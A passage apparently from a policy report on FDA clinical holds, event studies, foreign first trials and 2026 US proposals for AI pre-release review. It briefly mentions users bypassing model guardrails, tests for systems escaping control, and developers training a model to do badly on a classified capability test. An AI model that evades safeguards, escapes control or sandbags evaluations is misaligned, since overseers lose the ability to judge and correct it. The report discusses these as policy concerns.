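The FDA can also refer suspected violations to the SEC on its own initiative, as Legal 500's *SEC And FDA Formalize Information-Sharing Partnership* (2026) explains. National Law Review's *SEC and FDA Sign Memorandum of Understanding Formalizing Cross-Agency Information Sharing* notes that the agencies had already announced a referral procedure in 2004. The memorandum creates no new duty to disclose a hold. It mainly makes a false account of one riskier, since SEC staff can more easily compare a press release with the FDA letter it describes.

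### Calculating an abnormal return

Researchers measure the market's reaction to news with an event study, which compares a share's actual return with the return it would probably have had without the news. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Researchers estimate the expected return from how the share price moved before the event. The *Technical Appendix* to a study of orphan-drug designations, for example, uses the period from 120 to 11 trading days before each announcement. The gap before the announcement makes rumours or leaks less likely to distort the estimate.

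Suppose a company with one drug is worth $500 million, and its shares have moved by an average of 1.5 percent for every 1 percent move in an index of biotechnology shares. The company then announces a hold, and its shares fall by 32 percent on a day when the index falls by 2 percent.

1. The expected return is 1.5 × −2 percent = −3 percent.
2. The abnormal return is −32 − (−3) = −29 percent.
3. The loss associated with the news is 29 percent of $500 million, or $145 million.

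If the news takes several days to sink in, researchers add up the daily figures to get a cumulative abnormal return.

### Studies of similar news

No good event study appears to isolate clinical holds, so we have no reliable average for how far a company's share price falls when it announces a hold, or how far it recovers when the FDA lifts it. Studies of other bad news about drugs offer only a comparison.

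*How does news affect biopharma stock prices?* (Cho, Singh and Lo) analyses news releases of every kind. *The reaction of sponsor stock prices to clinical trial outcomes* (Singh, Rocafort and colleagues, 2022) and *Stock Market Returns and Clinical Trial Results of Investigational Compounds* (Hwang, 2013) study trial results.

| Study | News studied | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | 503,107 releases from 1,012 companies | 2000–2022 | Setbacks in drug development caused significant falls |
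| Singh and colleagues | Results of 13,807 trials | 2000–2020 | The type of company affected the reaction more than any other factor studied |
| Hwang | Results for 24 drugs at large companies | January 2011–May 2013 | After bad results, the median cumulative abnormal return was −1.7 percent by the next day |

Hwang's figure is a poor guide to how the market reacts to a small company's hold. It comes from only eight negative announcements, with a confidence interval running from a fall of 9.5 percent to a rise of 1 percent, and the companies all had other products. Singh and colleagues found that the market's reaction depended most on whether a company was an early-stage biotechnology firm or a large pharmaceutical one. A hold on a small company's only drug probably causes a fall much larger than 1.7 percent, but these studies don't show how much larger.

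A failed trial gives investors evidence about whether the drug works, while a hold may concern a missing document that the sponsor can supply in a month.

### What a share price can show about a hold

The $145 million loss in the example could reflect both the delay and a lower chance that the drug reaches the market. Suppose the company has $100 million in cash, so that investors value the drug at $400 million. If they expect the hold to last a year and discount future money at 15 percent a year, the delay alone reduces the drug's value to about $348 million. If they also lower its chance of reaching the market from 30 percent to 22 percent, its value falls to about $255 million, a total loss of about $145 million.

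Investors could also think the hold completely unjustified and expect it to last a little over three years. At the same discount rate, that delay would also cost the company about $145 million. The share price would fall by the same amount whether investors thought FDA had found a real danger or made an expensive mistake. The fall measures the loss investors expect, so we can't use it to judge whether the hold was right.

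A company's share price doesn't reflect most of what a hold is meant to achieve. If FDA stops a trial that would have injured ten people, shareholders may gain something from avoiding lawsuits, but the main benefit goes to the people who escaped injury. The price also leaves out the harm to patients who lose access to a useful drug. It may not even reflect all of the investors' losses. Biohaven had sold the rights to opakalim only weeks before it announced the partial hold, so some of the financial loss may have fallen on the buyer.

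*Event Studies*, a methods text, makes a similar distinction between a price reaction and the value an event creates. It cites evidence that the market's reaction to a corporate acquisition is essentially unrelated to later measures of how much value the deal created. Holds may be different, but this evidence is a reason not to assume that the first day's price forecasts a hold's effects well.

Researchers would also struggle to separate the effect of the hold from the effect of the news that caused it. If a company announces on the same morning that a patient has died and that the FDA has stopped its trial, the abnormal return reflects both. The Pharma Letter's *Clinical hold follows CRL for Atara* reported that Atara's shares fell when the company announced a hold linked to a recent rejection letter that had already caused a slump. If a company has already stopped its own trial, investors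 may have expected the hold, so its announcement could have little effect.

The stock market's reaction to the lifting of a hold has the same weakness. Suppose lifting a hold would add $100 million to a company's value, but investors already think there is an 80 percent chance that the FDA will lift it. The decision to lift it would then add only $20 million. So a small rebound wouldn't show that the hold had done little damage.

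Any sample of announced holds would also be unrepresentative, since most holds never become public. A small company has more reason to announce a hold that threatens its main drug, so the average fall in share price among announced holds would probably exaggerate the cost of an ordinary one.

A better study would start with FDA's full list of holds. It could then focus on cases where the injury became public at least a few days before the hold, and compare them with similar injuries that did not lead to a hold. This would come closer to measuring the market's reaction to FDA's decision, though only for listed companies.

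### Rejection letters since 2025

When FDA decides not to approve a marketing application in its current form, it sends the sponsor a "complete response letter". The name is confusing because the "complete response" to a hold comes from the sponsor. FDA published more than 200 of these letters in July 2025. That September, it promised to release future ones promptly and published 89 more about pending or withdrawn applications.

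FDA has since struggled to keep to this policy. It stopped releasing letters in April 2026 after an unnamed drug manufacturer petitioned against the practice. In July, Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* reported that publication had resumed. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that FDA appeared to have paused publication again by 12 November.

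The FDA doesn't appear to have extended the policy to hold letters. According to Studna, the agency asks sponsors in its October 2026 roadmap to disclose the existence of their INDs, but the roadmap includes no plan to publish hold letters.

### Should FDA publish hold letters?

The best evidence for publication comes from rejection letters. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* describes a 2015 analysis in which FDA researchers compared 61 rejection letters with the companies' press releases. The releases reflected only 93 of the FDA's 687 reasons for rejection, about 14 percent. The FDA argues in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) that such omissions risk misleading patients and investors.

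The 14 percent figure probably makes companies look worse than they were, because it counts minor reasons the same as fatal ones. But some omissions clearly matter. In BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, stock analyst Ritu Baral recalls a company that kept saying it needed more clarity from FDA about a rejection. When she obtained the letter and meeting minutes, she found that FDA had been clear and consistent. Companies that announce holds could also blame FDA for being vague.

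Other sponsors would benefit too. One expert in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) calls failures "first and foremost, sources of knowledge". This applies even more strongly to holds, because a company testing a similar drug could learn of a danger before it injured its own patients.

Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, raises a serious legal objection in BioSpace's *FDA's radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty*. She says publishing some rejection letters is "just not legal", because FDA's regulations treat the existence of an application as confidential. FDA has proposed that Congress give it explicit authority, and it also plans a rule that would end the presumption of confidentiality for marketing applications. Neither change would necessarily cover INDs, which have their own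 confidentiality rule.

Publication could also help competitors. The 2026 petition claims that one rejection letter gave them a roadmap to approval. A hold letter could do more damage because it may reveal how a company makes a drug that is still years from the market. According to BioSpace's *FDA freezes CRL trove as ‘radical transparency’ push hits speedbump*, the petitioner wants FDA to notify the manufacturer before publishing a letter and allow ten days for objections. That seems a reasonable safeguard for hold letters too.

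Redacting hold letters would take a lot of work. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, said the agency had decided against publishing rejection letters because of the staff time needed to redact them, not because industry objected. The first batch of published rejection letters contained about 40 for each year it covered, though it did not necessarily include every rejection. FDA issued nearly 500 holds in 2022, so it could have more than ten times as many hold letters to redact each year.

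Publication might also make sponsors less open with FDA. RAPS reports that Eva Temkin, a lawyer who formerly worked at the agency, thinks the real-time release of rejection letters could hinder discussion with sponsors. A published hold letter could also publicise a suspicion that turns out to be wrong, as FDA's suspicion about the gene editing in Allogene's cell therapy did. A sponsor that expected publication would have another reason to withdraw its IND before day 30.

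The case for publishing something is still stronger, but FDA doesn't have to publish everything at once. If people have already received the drug, the agency could announce within a few days which trial is on hold, whether the hold is full or partial, and the general reason. Patients deciding whether to join a related trial need that information quickly. The redacted letter could follow when the hold ends, or after a year if the hold is still in place. By then the sponsor would have had a chance to answer it. The same rule should cover universities and private companies, whose patients face the same risks. Publishing anonymous summaries of withdrawn INDs, as suggested earlier, would keep sponsors from avoiding disclosure by withdrawing before day 30.

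## Running first trials abroad

A company that wants to avoid a clinical hold can run its first trial in another country. FDA's rules don't require an IND for a trial that takes place entirely abroad, so the agency can't stop one, and it will often accept the results later. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan from FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services, aims to bring early trials back from China and Australia. The former FDA regulator Richard Pazdur and the journalist Steven Usdin write in an editorial that US patients may wait longer for experimental treatments if the trials don't come back. They also expect China's rise to lead to more drugs and perhaps lower prices, according to Axios' *China's rise threatens the drug world's status quo* (2026).

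The law imposes the thirty-day wait on almost every sponsor, but the wait may not be why some run their first trials abroad. Some of the countries that attract these trials have longer official reviews than the United States.

### Who reviews a first trial, and for how long

Most Australian trials use the Clinical Trial Notification scheme, which works as follows:

1. The sponsor, which must be an Australian entity, sends the protocol and the safety data to a human research ethics committee, the local equivalent of an IRB.
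2. The committee reviews the science as well as the ethics and decides whether the trial may go ahead.
3. The hospital or clinic decides whether to host it.
4. The sponsor notifies the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), the national regulator, and pays a fee.
5. The trial may begin.

In *HHS Budget Hearings Offer Rare Opportunity to Reform FDA*, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group, argues for copying Australia's system and describes the role of the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) as largely administrative. The TGA can still order a trial to stop if continuing it would be against the public interest. Under a separate scheme, it must also approve trials of some of the riskiest biological products before they start.

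Mondaq's *The Race For Clinical Trials*, a law firm's commentary, puts the time to the first dose at five to six weeks. HHS reports that Australian sponsors get "regulatory approval" in as little as 21 to 28 days. TGA doesn't approve trials under the notification scheme, so this presumably means the ethics committee's decision. An Australian sponsor therefore waits about as long for its committee as an American sponsor does for FDA, but the American sponsor also needs an IRB's approval. HHS took its Australian figures from a white paper, dated July 2016 by its file name, from Novotech, a company that runs trials for drug sponsors. More recent figures from a source with less commercial interest would be better evidence.

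In China, a trial may begin if the national regulator, NMPA, raises no objection to the application within 60 working days. NMPA (2025) dates this rule to 2019 and gives an average review time of about 50 working days. That is roughly ten weeks, more than twice FDA's thirty calendar days. In September 2025 NMPA added a track of 30 working days, or about six weeks, for certain innovative drugs. According to the consultancy Cisema's account of the draft rule, an application whose review runs late on this track moves to the 60-day track, so the trial can't start just because NMPA hasn't objected by day 30.

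HHS also reports that China makes applicants commit to starting their trial within 12 weeks of applying. This probably applies only to the faster track, since HHS cites NMPA's explanation of that track. FDA has no similar rule to stop sponsors from wasting the time a quick review saves.

Some Chinese trials skip the national review. For example, doctors can start their own trials of cell and gene therapies. HHS says this gives China more flexibility but somewhat less oversight and quality control. An American doctor would need an IND to do the same. This difference could easily affect where a company runs its first trial of such a therapy.

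Harpreet Singh, a former FDA oncology director, told BioSpace that trials start faster and cost less in Spain, Australia and China than in the United States. Spain follows the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, which gives authorities 10 days to check that an application is complete, 45 to assess it and 5 to announce a decision. Questions to the sponsor can add more than a month to these 60 days. If a country misses the last deadline, the conclusion of the scientific assessment counts as its decision. This default is safer than FDA's because a sponsor can benefit from a missed deadline only after the science has been assessed.

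| Route | Who reviews before the first dose | Official or reported time | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | FDA and an IRB | 30 days for FDA | The trial may start if an IRB has approved it |
| Australia, notification scheme | Ethics committee and hospital | About 3 to 4 weeks for review, 5 to 6 to the first dose | The trial can't start without the committee's approval |
| China, ordinary track | NMPA and an ethics committee | 60 working days for NMPA, about 12 weeks | NMPA's silence counts as approval |
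| China, faster track | NMPA and an ethics committee | 30 working days for NMPA, about 6 weeks | The application moves to the ordinary track |
| European Union | National authorities and an ethics committee | 60 days without questions | The completed scientific assessment decides |

### When FDA accepts results from abroad

Under section 312.120 of its regulations, FDA accepts a well-designed and well-conducted foreign study as support for an IND or a marketing application, even if the sponsor ran it without an IND. The study must have followed good clinical practice, an international standard for trials that includes prior approval by an independent ethics committee and informed consent from the subjects. FDA must also be able to inspect the site to check the data if it thinks that necessary.

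If a study doesn't meet these conditions, the FDA won't accept it as support but will still examine the data. This makes sense because even a badly run trial can reveal a dangerous side effect. A separate rule for marketing applications that rely on foreign data alone requires, among other things, that the results apply to American patients and medical practice.

If the sponsor later wants to test the drug in the United States, it still has to file an IND and wait thirty days. In November 2026 Cyclarity Therapeutics (2026) announced that FDA had cleared its IND for a clogged-artery drug it was already testing in Australia. The company plans to start an American trial in early 2027. FDA's reviewers had no say in how the Australian subjects received their first doses, but a sponsor in this position can give the reviewers human data that a first-in-human IND would lack.

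FDA often reviews foreign evidence. *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026), an alert from the law firm Cooley, cites a 2010 HHS report that 80 percent of marketing applications contained data from foreign studies. Some members of Congress now want to stop FDA from considering certain Chinese trial data in support of an IND. Mondaq reports that they cite patient safety, human rights and government influence. A ban would make trials in China less attractive to companies that want to sell in the United States. But it could also deprive FDA's reviewers of human data that would make the American trial safer, so inspecting more Chinese sites seems better.

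### What the trial counts show

According to HHS, China's share of the world's Phase 1 trials first passed the American share in 2021. HHS also reports that China passed the United States in registered trials of all kinds in 2024, with more than 7,100 registrations, or 39 percent of the world total. *From Free Rider to Innovator* (Barwick, Xia and Xia, 2026) dates the same change to 2020. Asimov Press' *China's Clinical Trial Boom* counts nearly 2,000 trials begun in China in 2023, up from about 600 in 2017. All three sources show rapid growth in Chinese trials, but they evidently don't count the same trials.

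The size of China's lead is even less certain. Cooley reports that Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, said in April 2026 that China had been starting four times as many Phase 1 trials as the United States since at least 2024. But ITIF (2026), a think tank that wants Washington to respond more forcefully to China, puts the United States slightly ahead in trials of the most innovative drugs in 2025. The American share was 33 percent, down from 45 percent in 2016, and China's was 30 percent. Makary's figure could include many small studies of copies and variants of existing drugs.

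A country's share of trials can also fall even if no trials move abroad. Suppose the United States runs 400 of the world's 1,000 Phase 1 trials. If Chinese companies then start 600 more in China, the American share drops from 40 to 25 percent.

Much of China's growth seems to be of this kind. Chinese companies account for 88 percent of the increase since 2015, according to a summary of Barwick and colleagues' research by SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy. Barwick and colleagues attribute 43 percent of the growth in cancer trials to a reform of China's national drug insurance, which gave companies a much larger market in return for lower prices. They attribute another 24 percent to accumulated scientific knowledge and researchers moving to China, and give other government policies a minor role.

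Faster reviews may still have helped. Approval for a human trial in China once took 501 days, according to ITIF's *China's Burgeoning Biopharmaceutical Competitiveness Demands a US Response* (2026). Cutting more than a year from that process was a far larger change than abolishing the FDA's thirty-day wait would be.

Researchers could learn more about relocation if they sorted registered trials by the sponsor's home country and tracked, for each type of drug, how often American companies run their first trials abroad. That would show whether trials had moved but not why. To learn why, researchers could compare drugs that qualify for China's faster track with similar drugs that don't, and see whether foreign companies moved more trials of the qualifying drugs to China after September 2025.

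### Does the thirty-day wait drive trials away?

According to HHS, an average of 380 days passes between a sponsor's request for a pre-IND meeting and its filing of the IND. Makary used the same number and compared it with 220 days in China, but he counted until the trial may begin. On either definition, FDA's thirty-day wait is only 7 or 8 percent of the time from the meeting request until the trial may begin.

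China is a worse fit for the theory that the wait drives trials away. If Makary's definition is right and a Chinese review takes the average of 50 working days, or about 70 calendar days, a Chinese sponsor spends about 150 days on the work before filing, and an American sponsor spends about 350. China's whole advantage therefore arises before filing, and its slower review reduces that advantage.

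Some of those 350 days are also due to sponsors rather than FDA. A company that asks for a meeting before it has done its animal studies will take longer to file than one that asks afterwards. HHS reports a range of almost 700 days, so sponsors differ a great deal in how ready they are.

Further delays come after FDA has allowed the trial. HHS reports that IRB approval and contract negotiations can add as much as 13 months. Singh said that FDA "is not the primary source of most delays in early phase clinical trials" and blamed IRBs and the hospitals and clinics that run the trials. Hilary Marston, FDA's former chief medical officer, agreed that "until we take care of the site issues, we're getting nowhere". Singh's current employer runs trials abroad for clients, which gives her direct experience of the differences but also some interest in recommending foreign sites.

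Companies also run first trials abroad to save money and enrol patients faster. Mondaq reports that Australia offers a 43.5 percent tax rebate on research spending. If all the costs of a $3 million trial qualified, the company would save about $1.3 million, which is more than most small companies lose by waiting a month. Trials in China can enrol patients two to three times faster than American ones, partly because many patients there haven't had other treatments that would exclude them.

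FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) says Phase 1 trials may take up to two years to complete in the United States, compared with nine months in China. The National Law Review's *FDA Opens Applications for New Pilot to Shorten Drug Approval Times* misreported this as two years to *initiate* a trial, which makes paperwork seem to be the cause of the delay. FDA's figure includes the time spent recruiting and treating subjects, which a faster IND review can't shorten.

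The best argument against the wait is that it holds up other work. Some IRBs don't look at a protocol until the IND is in effect. Sponsors also can't advertise a study, screen patients or seek their consent during the thirty days, according to a passage that the Taxpayers Protection Alliance quotes. The earlier estimate that half of all sponsors might need the month for other preparations may therefore be too high. But even when the wait delays a sponsor by the full thirty days, that is much less than the delays before filing and at the trial sites.

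The possibility of a hold may matter more than the thirty-day wait. FDA says that sponsors routinely submit too much data because they fear a hold. Some send more than six months of stability data, for example, when FDA only needs enough to cover the trial. Dave Penake, a biotech chief executive, told BioSpace that the United States also requires some animal data before the first dose that other countries don't ask for until Phase 2. FDA expects clearer requirements to save companies 6 to 12 months. Even if the saving is only half that, unnecessary preparation delays the affected companies much longer than holds delay the average new IND (about three weeks, by the earlier estimate).

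FDA's projection deserves some caution, because the agency tried to solve the same problem with its 1995 guidance, and sponsors have evidently kept sending too much. An extra study may delay a company by a few months, but a hold on its only drug could ruin it, so many companies will probably run the study whatever FDA says on its website.

### Operation TrialBlazer and the expedited pilot

HHS announced Operation TrialBlazer on 22 June 2026. Under the plan, FDA will clarify which manufacturing and animal data a first trial needs, and it has opened a telephone line for sponsors' questions. FDA is also considering a rule that would require a single IRB for trials at several sites. Penake thinks that central IRBs could save 6 to 12 months. But the lawyer Heidi Gertner pointed out that institutions don't like giving up oversight of their own patients and staff. The rule would also do little for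 a first trial at a single clinic.

The Expedited IND pilot is the part closest to the thirty-day wait. It works as follows:

1. A sponsor applies together with one "qualified research institution", such as an academic medical centre, a contract research company or a regulatory adviser.
2. The institution checks for conflicts of interest, signs an agreement with the sponsor, and gives written advice on the animal studies, the manufacturing and the clinical plan.
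3. The sponsor submits each part of the IND when it is ready. FDA reads it along with the institution's advice and comments on it.
4. The sponsor files the complete IND, and the usual thirty days begin.

FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Program is voluntary. FDA opened applications in September, with a deadline of 30 October, and expects to select eight to ten pairs of sponsors and institutions by 18 December, according to Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications*. BioCentury (2026) expects the first IND submissions in 2027.

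The pilot aims to prevent holds by giving early advice, but it is far too small to show whether this works. Even if the advice had no effect, there would be about a 39 percent chance of no holds among ten INDs at CDER's 2013 hold rate of 8.9 percent. FDA is also choosing participants competitively, so they will probably be better prepared than most sponsors. A fairer test would choose at random among applicants who meet a minimum standard, then compare how long those chosen and those not chosen took to reach the first dose.

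The FDA asked the public whether the pilot might compromise subjects' safety, and how to prevent conflicts of interest if an institution also serves as the sponsor's IRB. An institution that has spent months helping a company write its IND shouldn't then judge whether the trial is ethical, because it would be reviewing its own advice. Contract research companies raise a similar problem, since one that hopes to run the trial has a reason to say the trial is ready.

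These conflicts are tolerable while FDA reads the data itself. They would matter much more if FDA began to rely on the institutions' advice to save time. FDA (2026) mentions that the pilot could lead to a formal system for accrediting the institutions. Before that happens, FDA should publish how often its reviewers found a serious problem that the institution had missed.

Faster reviews also don't improve bad trials, as Francisco Beca, an executive at a company that uses AI to plan trials, points out in *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays* (Bilodeau, 2026). He thinks sponsors often fall short on trial design.

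### The proposal for a notification pathway

FDA has asked Congress for a larger change. Its budget proposal for fiscal 2027 includes a "Clinical Trial Notification Pathway" as an alternative to what it calls the "burdensome" IND, according to NSCEB, a congressional commission on biotechnology. Cooley describes the pathway as optional, meant for certain Phase 1 trials, and more reliant on existing evidence and alternatives to animal tests. BioSpace reported in April that details remained sparse.

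Several members of Congress have similar ideas, though none is law yet. Senator Bill Cassidy proposed a pilot for low-risk Phase 1 trials in February, and in May Representative Jake Auchincloss released a draft bill that would let FDA certify outside organisations to oversee some first trials. The FDA Group's *House Appropriators Tell FDA to Accelerate its IND Sign-Off* reports that the House Appropriations Committee encouraged a pilot in which IRBs at academic medical centres would review lower-risk INDs, with expert support from FDA or others.

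The committee's version would revive the dispute of the early 1980s over whether IRBs have the expertise to replace FDA's reviewers. Australia's scheme depends on ethics committees that review the science or get experts to do it. If Congress let American sponsors notify FDA instead of waiting thirty days, but didn't give IRBs toxicologists of their own, some American trials would begin with less scientific review than Australian ones.

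Congress should also ask for evidence on safety, because the case for the Australian model rests mostly on speed and cost. Comparing serious injuries in similar first trials in Australia and the United States would be difficult because such injuries are rare, but it would address the main reason for FDA review of these trials. Until someone makes that comparison, Congress should limit any notification pathway to drugs from familiar classes at doses well below those that harmed animals. The evidence on delays suggests that shortening the work before filing and fixing the problems at trial sites would bring back more trials than a notification pathway would.

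### Releasing an AI model abroad

An AI developer could avoid a national hold more easily than a drug company if the hold covered only releases inside the country. A drug trial in Sydney doesn't expose anyone in Chicago to the drug, and the sponsor still needs FDA's permission to sell it in the United States. But if a developer published a model's weights in another country, people everywhere could download them within hours. With a hosted model, the developer could refuse American customers, though some would disguise their location. A hold should therefore apply to the developer and cover release anywhere in the world. An American company could then avoid it only by moving itself or the model abroad, which is much harder than launching abroad first. The drug evidence suggests that a predictable month's wait would rarely be enough reason to move. The hold still wouldn't bind a foreign developer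 with no business in the United States, so the United States would need agreements with the other countries where companies build frontier models, particularly to cover open weights.

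## Waiting periods and release blocks for AI models in 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of new AI models. Members of Congress then proposed stricter measures, including a thirty-day wait before release and emergency orders against models already in use.

### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security sixty days to design the review. It works as follows:

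1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, decides this using a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities.
2. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
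3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Fortune imprecisely described the period as a month's vetting before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 October, the government would get access no earlier than 1 September. The order sets no minimum gap between 1 October and the public launch.

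Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offers a week's access meets the order's terms. If the NSA finds something alarming in that week, the order gives it no power to postpone the release. The developer is then like a drug sponsor that receives advisory comments from the FDA without a clinical hold.

The order's test covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Because the test is classified, developers can't check in advance whether a model will be covered unless officials share their assessments. Publishing the test would let developers train a model to do badly on it. But the FDA's experience before 1995, when sponsors spent months on reports the agency didn't need, suggests that developers will waste effort if they have to guess what reviewers want.

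Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer applies only to that section, so it does not rule out the government blocking a release under other laws. Section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already have under those laws.

### How ninety days became thirty

Trump had planned to sign a nearly identical order in May. He cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against it overnight, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some industry officials had wanted to cut the May draft's 90 days of access to 14.

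The thirty-day period looks more like a compromise between 90 and 14 days than a figure taken from drug law, although FDA's review also lasts thirty days. Lennett notes that some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", but they could as easily have been referring to marketing approval. None of these accounts shows that the drafters had the IND in mind.

Critics disagreed about whether the order did too little or too much. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntary nature a "continuing fiction" and warned that open-ended orders like this one give officials more ways to control AI development.

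Two law firms expected the order to matter more than its wording suggests. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says that taking part may become an industry norm. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days, and says the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight.

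Thierer's point about voluntarism is plausible. A developer may have reasons to cooperate that don't appear in the order, such as wanting federal contracts or fearing a stricter law. But unlike a drug sponsor, it doesn't need government approval under the order to sell its product. A developer under heavy commercial pressure could skip the review when it would be most useful.

### The export letter to Anthropic

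The government had at least one way to restrict a model without a new law. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that in June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. The department uses such letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. This one covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and came after researchers found that users could bypass the models' safety guardrails.

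Mills calls this the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. Mills's account of the letter between the company and the government is secondhand, so the stated reason deserves some caution.

If the account is right, the government told developers in June that it was not creating a licensing requirement for new models, and that same month required one developer to get licences to export two new models. The two actions are legally compatible because export law already existed and the order did not change it. But developers would still have seen that the government had options other than the voluntary review.

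An export licence is a default-block rule, since the exporter can't ship while waiting for an answer. But it fits the reported problem badly, because a guardrail that users can bypass is as dangerous in the United States as abroad, and the licence restricts only exports. It is also unclear how far a control on weights reaches a hosted model, whose users never receive them. The FDA's hold suits a safety defect better because it stops the activity that exposes people to the risk, wherever in the country it takes place.

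### A thirty-day review by the NSA

On the day Trump signed the June order, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, called it a step in the right direction but said that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). On 18 September he announced the American AI Security Act, which would make the review mandatory.

New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes the bill as introduced that day. MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, dates the formal introduction to 10 November, when Gottheimer filed it with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. By its account, the review would run like this:

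1. Before releasing a covered model, the developer gives the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.
2. The NSA has 30 days to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The review may be extended once, by another 30 days.
3. The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before it deploys the model.
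4. If the government doesn't finish the review in time, the developer may deploy anyway.

This bill is the proposal closest to the IND. It has the same initial period and default, although nothing in either account suggests that the drafters copied the drug rule. The bill is stricter about later changes. A drug sponsor can raise the dose or add a new study without another thirty-day wait, but an AI developer would have to repeat the review after every substantial modification.

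A developer that substantially modified a model four times a year would spend between 120 and 240 days under review. It could work on the next version during the reviews, so its research would be delayed less. The burden would depend heavily on how the Commerce Department, which would write the regulations, defined "substantial". If the definition covered every routine update, the NSA would have too many reviews to do any of them well.

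The bill would also give the NSA's recommendations more force than FDA's comments have. FDA must find one of the listed grounds before it can stop a trial, but MeriTalk reports no equivalent minimum level of danger for an NSA recommendation. It also doesn't report who would decide whether a developer had carried out a recommendation. If the NSA had to confirm that, the developer could wait indefinitely after the review period ended, much as a sponsor whose trial is on hold waits for FDA.

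An overworked reviewer could exploit the same gap by recommending "further testing before release" on day 59, which would prevent the model from being released by default. Requiring reviewers to name the dangerous capability and the remedy would make this harder.

The default makes the NSA's staffing crucial, because an unfinished review has no effect. Gottheimer has urged Congress to give the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, more people and money. Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in fiscal 2027, including more than $60 million for hiring. The funding would help local governments and hospitals defend themselves, but under the bill the reviewers would work at the NSA.

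### A duty to take part in testing, with no deadline

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had introduced a stricter bill a year earlier. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would bar a developer from deploying an advanced AI system unless it takes part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The developer would also have to hand over, on request, what the department needs for the tests, which may include the system's code, training data and weights. The definition of "deploy" includes publishing an open-source system.

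The department would test for dangers such as a system escaping control. In these tests, it would use attacks at least as good as those expected from real users trying to defeat the system's safeguards. The department would then give the developer a formal report on the risks.

The bill sets no standard that a system must pass, so a developer that cooperated fully could lawfully deploy even after receiving a terrible report. The bill blocks developers who refuse to cooperate. This is somewhat like the FDA's insufficient-information ground for a clinical hold, but the bill has no equivalent to the FDA's grounds that concern actual danger.

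The bill also sets no deadline for the tests, and its text leaves the meaning of "participate" unclear. If the word means only enrolling in the programme and answering requests, a developer could deploy on the day it sends the files. If it means waiting for the report, the department could delay a release indefinitely by working slowly or asking for more. The FDA's fixed thirty-day wait avoids this problem.

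A developer that breaks the rule would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. For a company with revenue of $5 billion a year, or about $13.7 million a day, the minimum fine would be around 7 percent of revenue. A company in a close race might accept that cost for a few weeks, though a court could impose a larger fine.

Under Hawley's bill, testing would serve partly as research for a later law. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, which could include licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Gathering evidence first is sensible, but the bill would give the government access to a company's most valuable secrets before Congress had decided what the government could do with the results.

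### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D), has no fixed waiting period. A developer must publish a safety report on a new frontier model before or when it deploys the model, and can deploy as soon as the report is published. Until 1970, drug sponsors could likewise start human trials as soon as they filed an IND.

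Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or help with a biological weapon.

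The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". On that wording, the risk has to exist now, but the harm could be years away. A foreseeable risk of a cyberattack next year would arguably qualify today. A court might well read the term more narrowly, because "imminent" suggests that the harm is about to happen, and Congress is unlikely to have added the word for no reason. The sponsors should settle this in the text, because the definition determines whether the power covers only emergencies or extends to most dangerous models.

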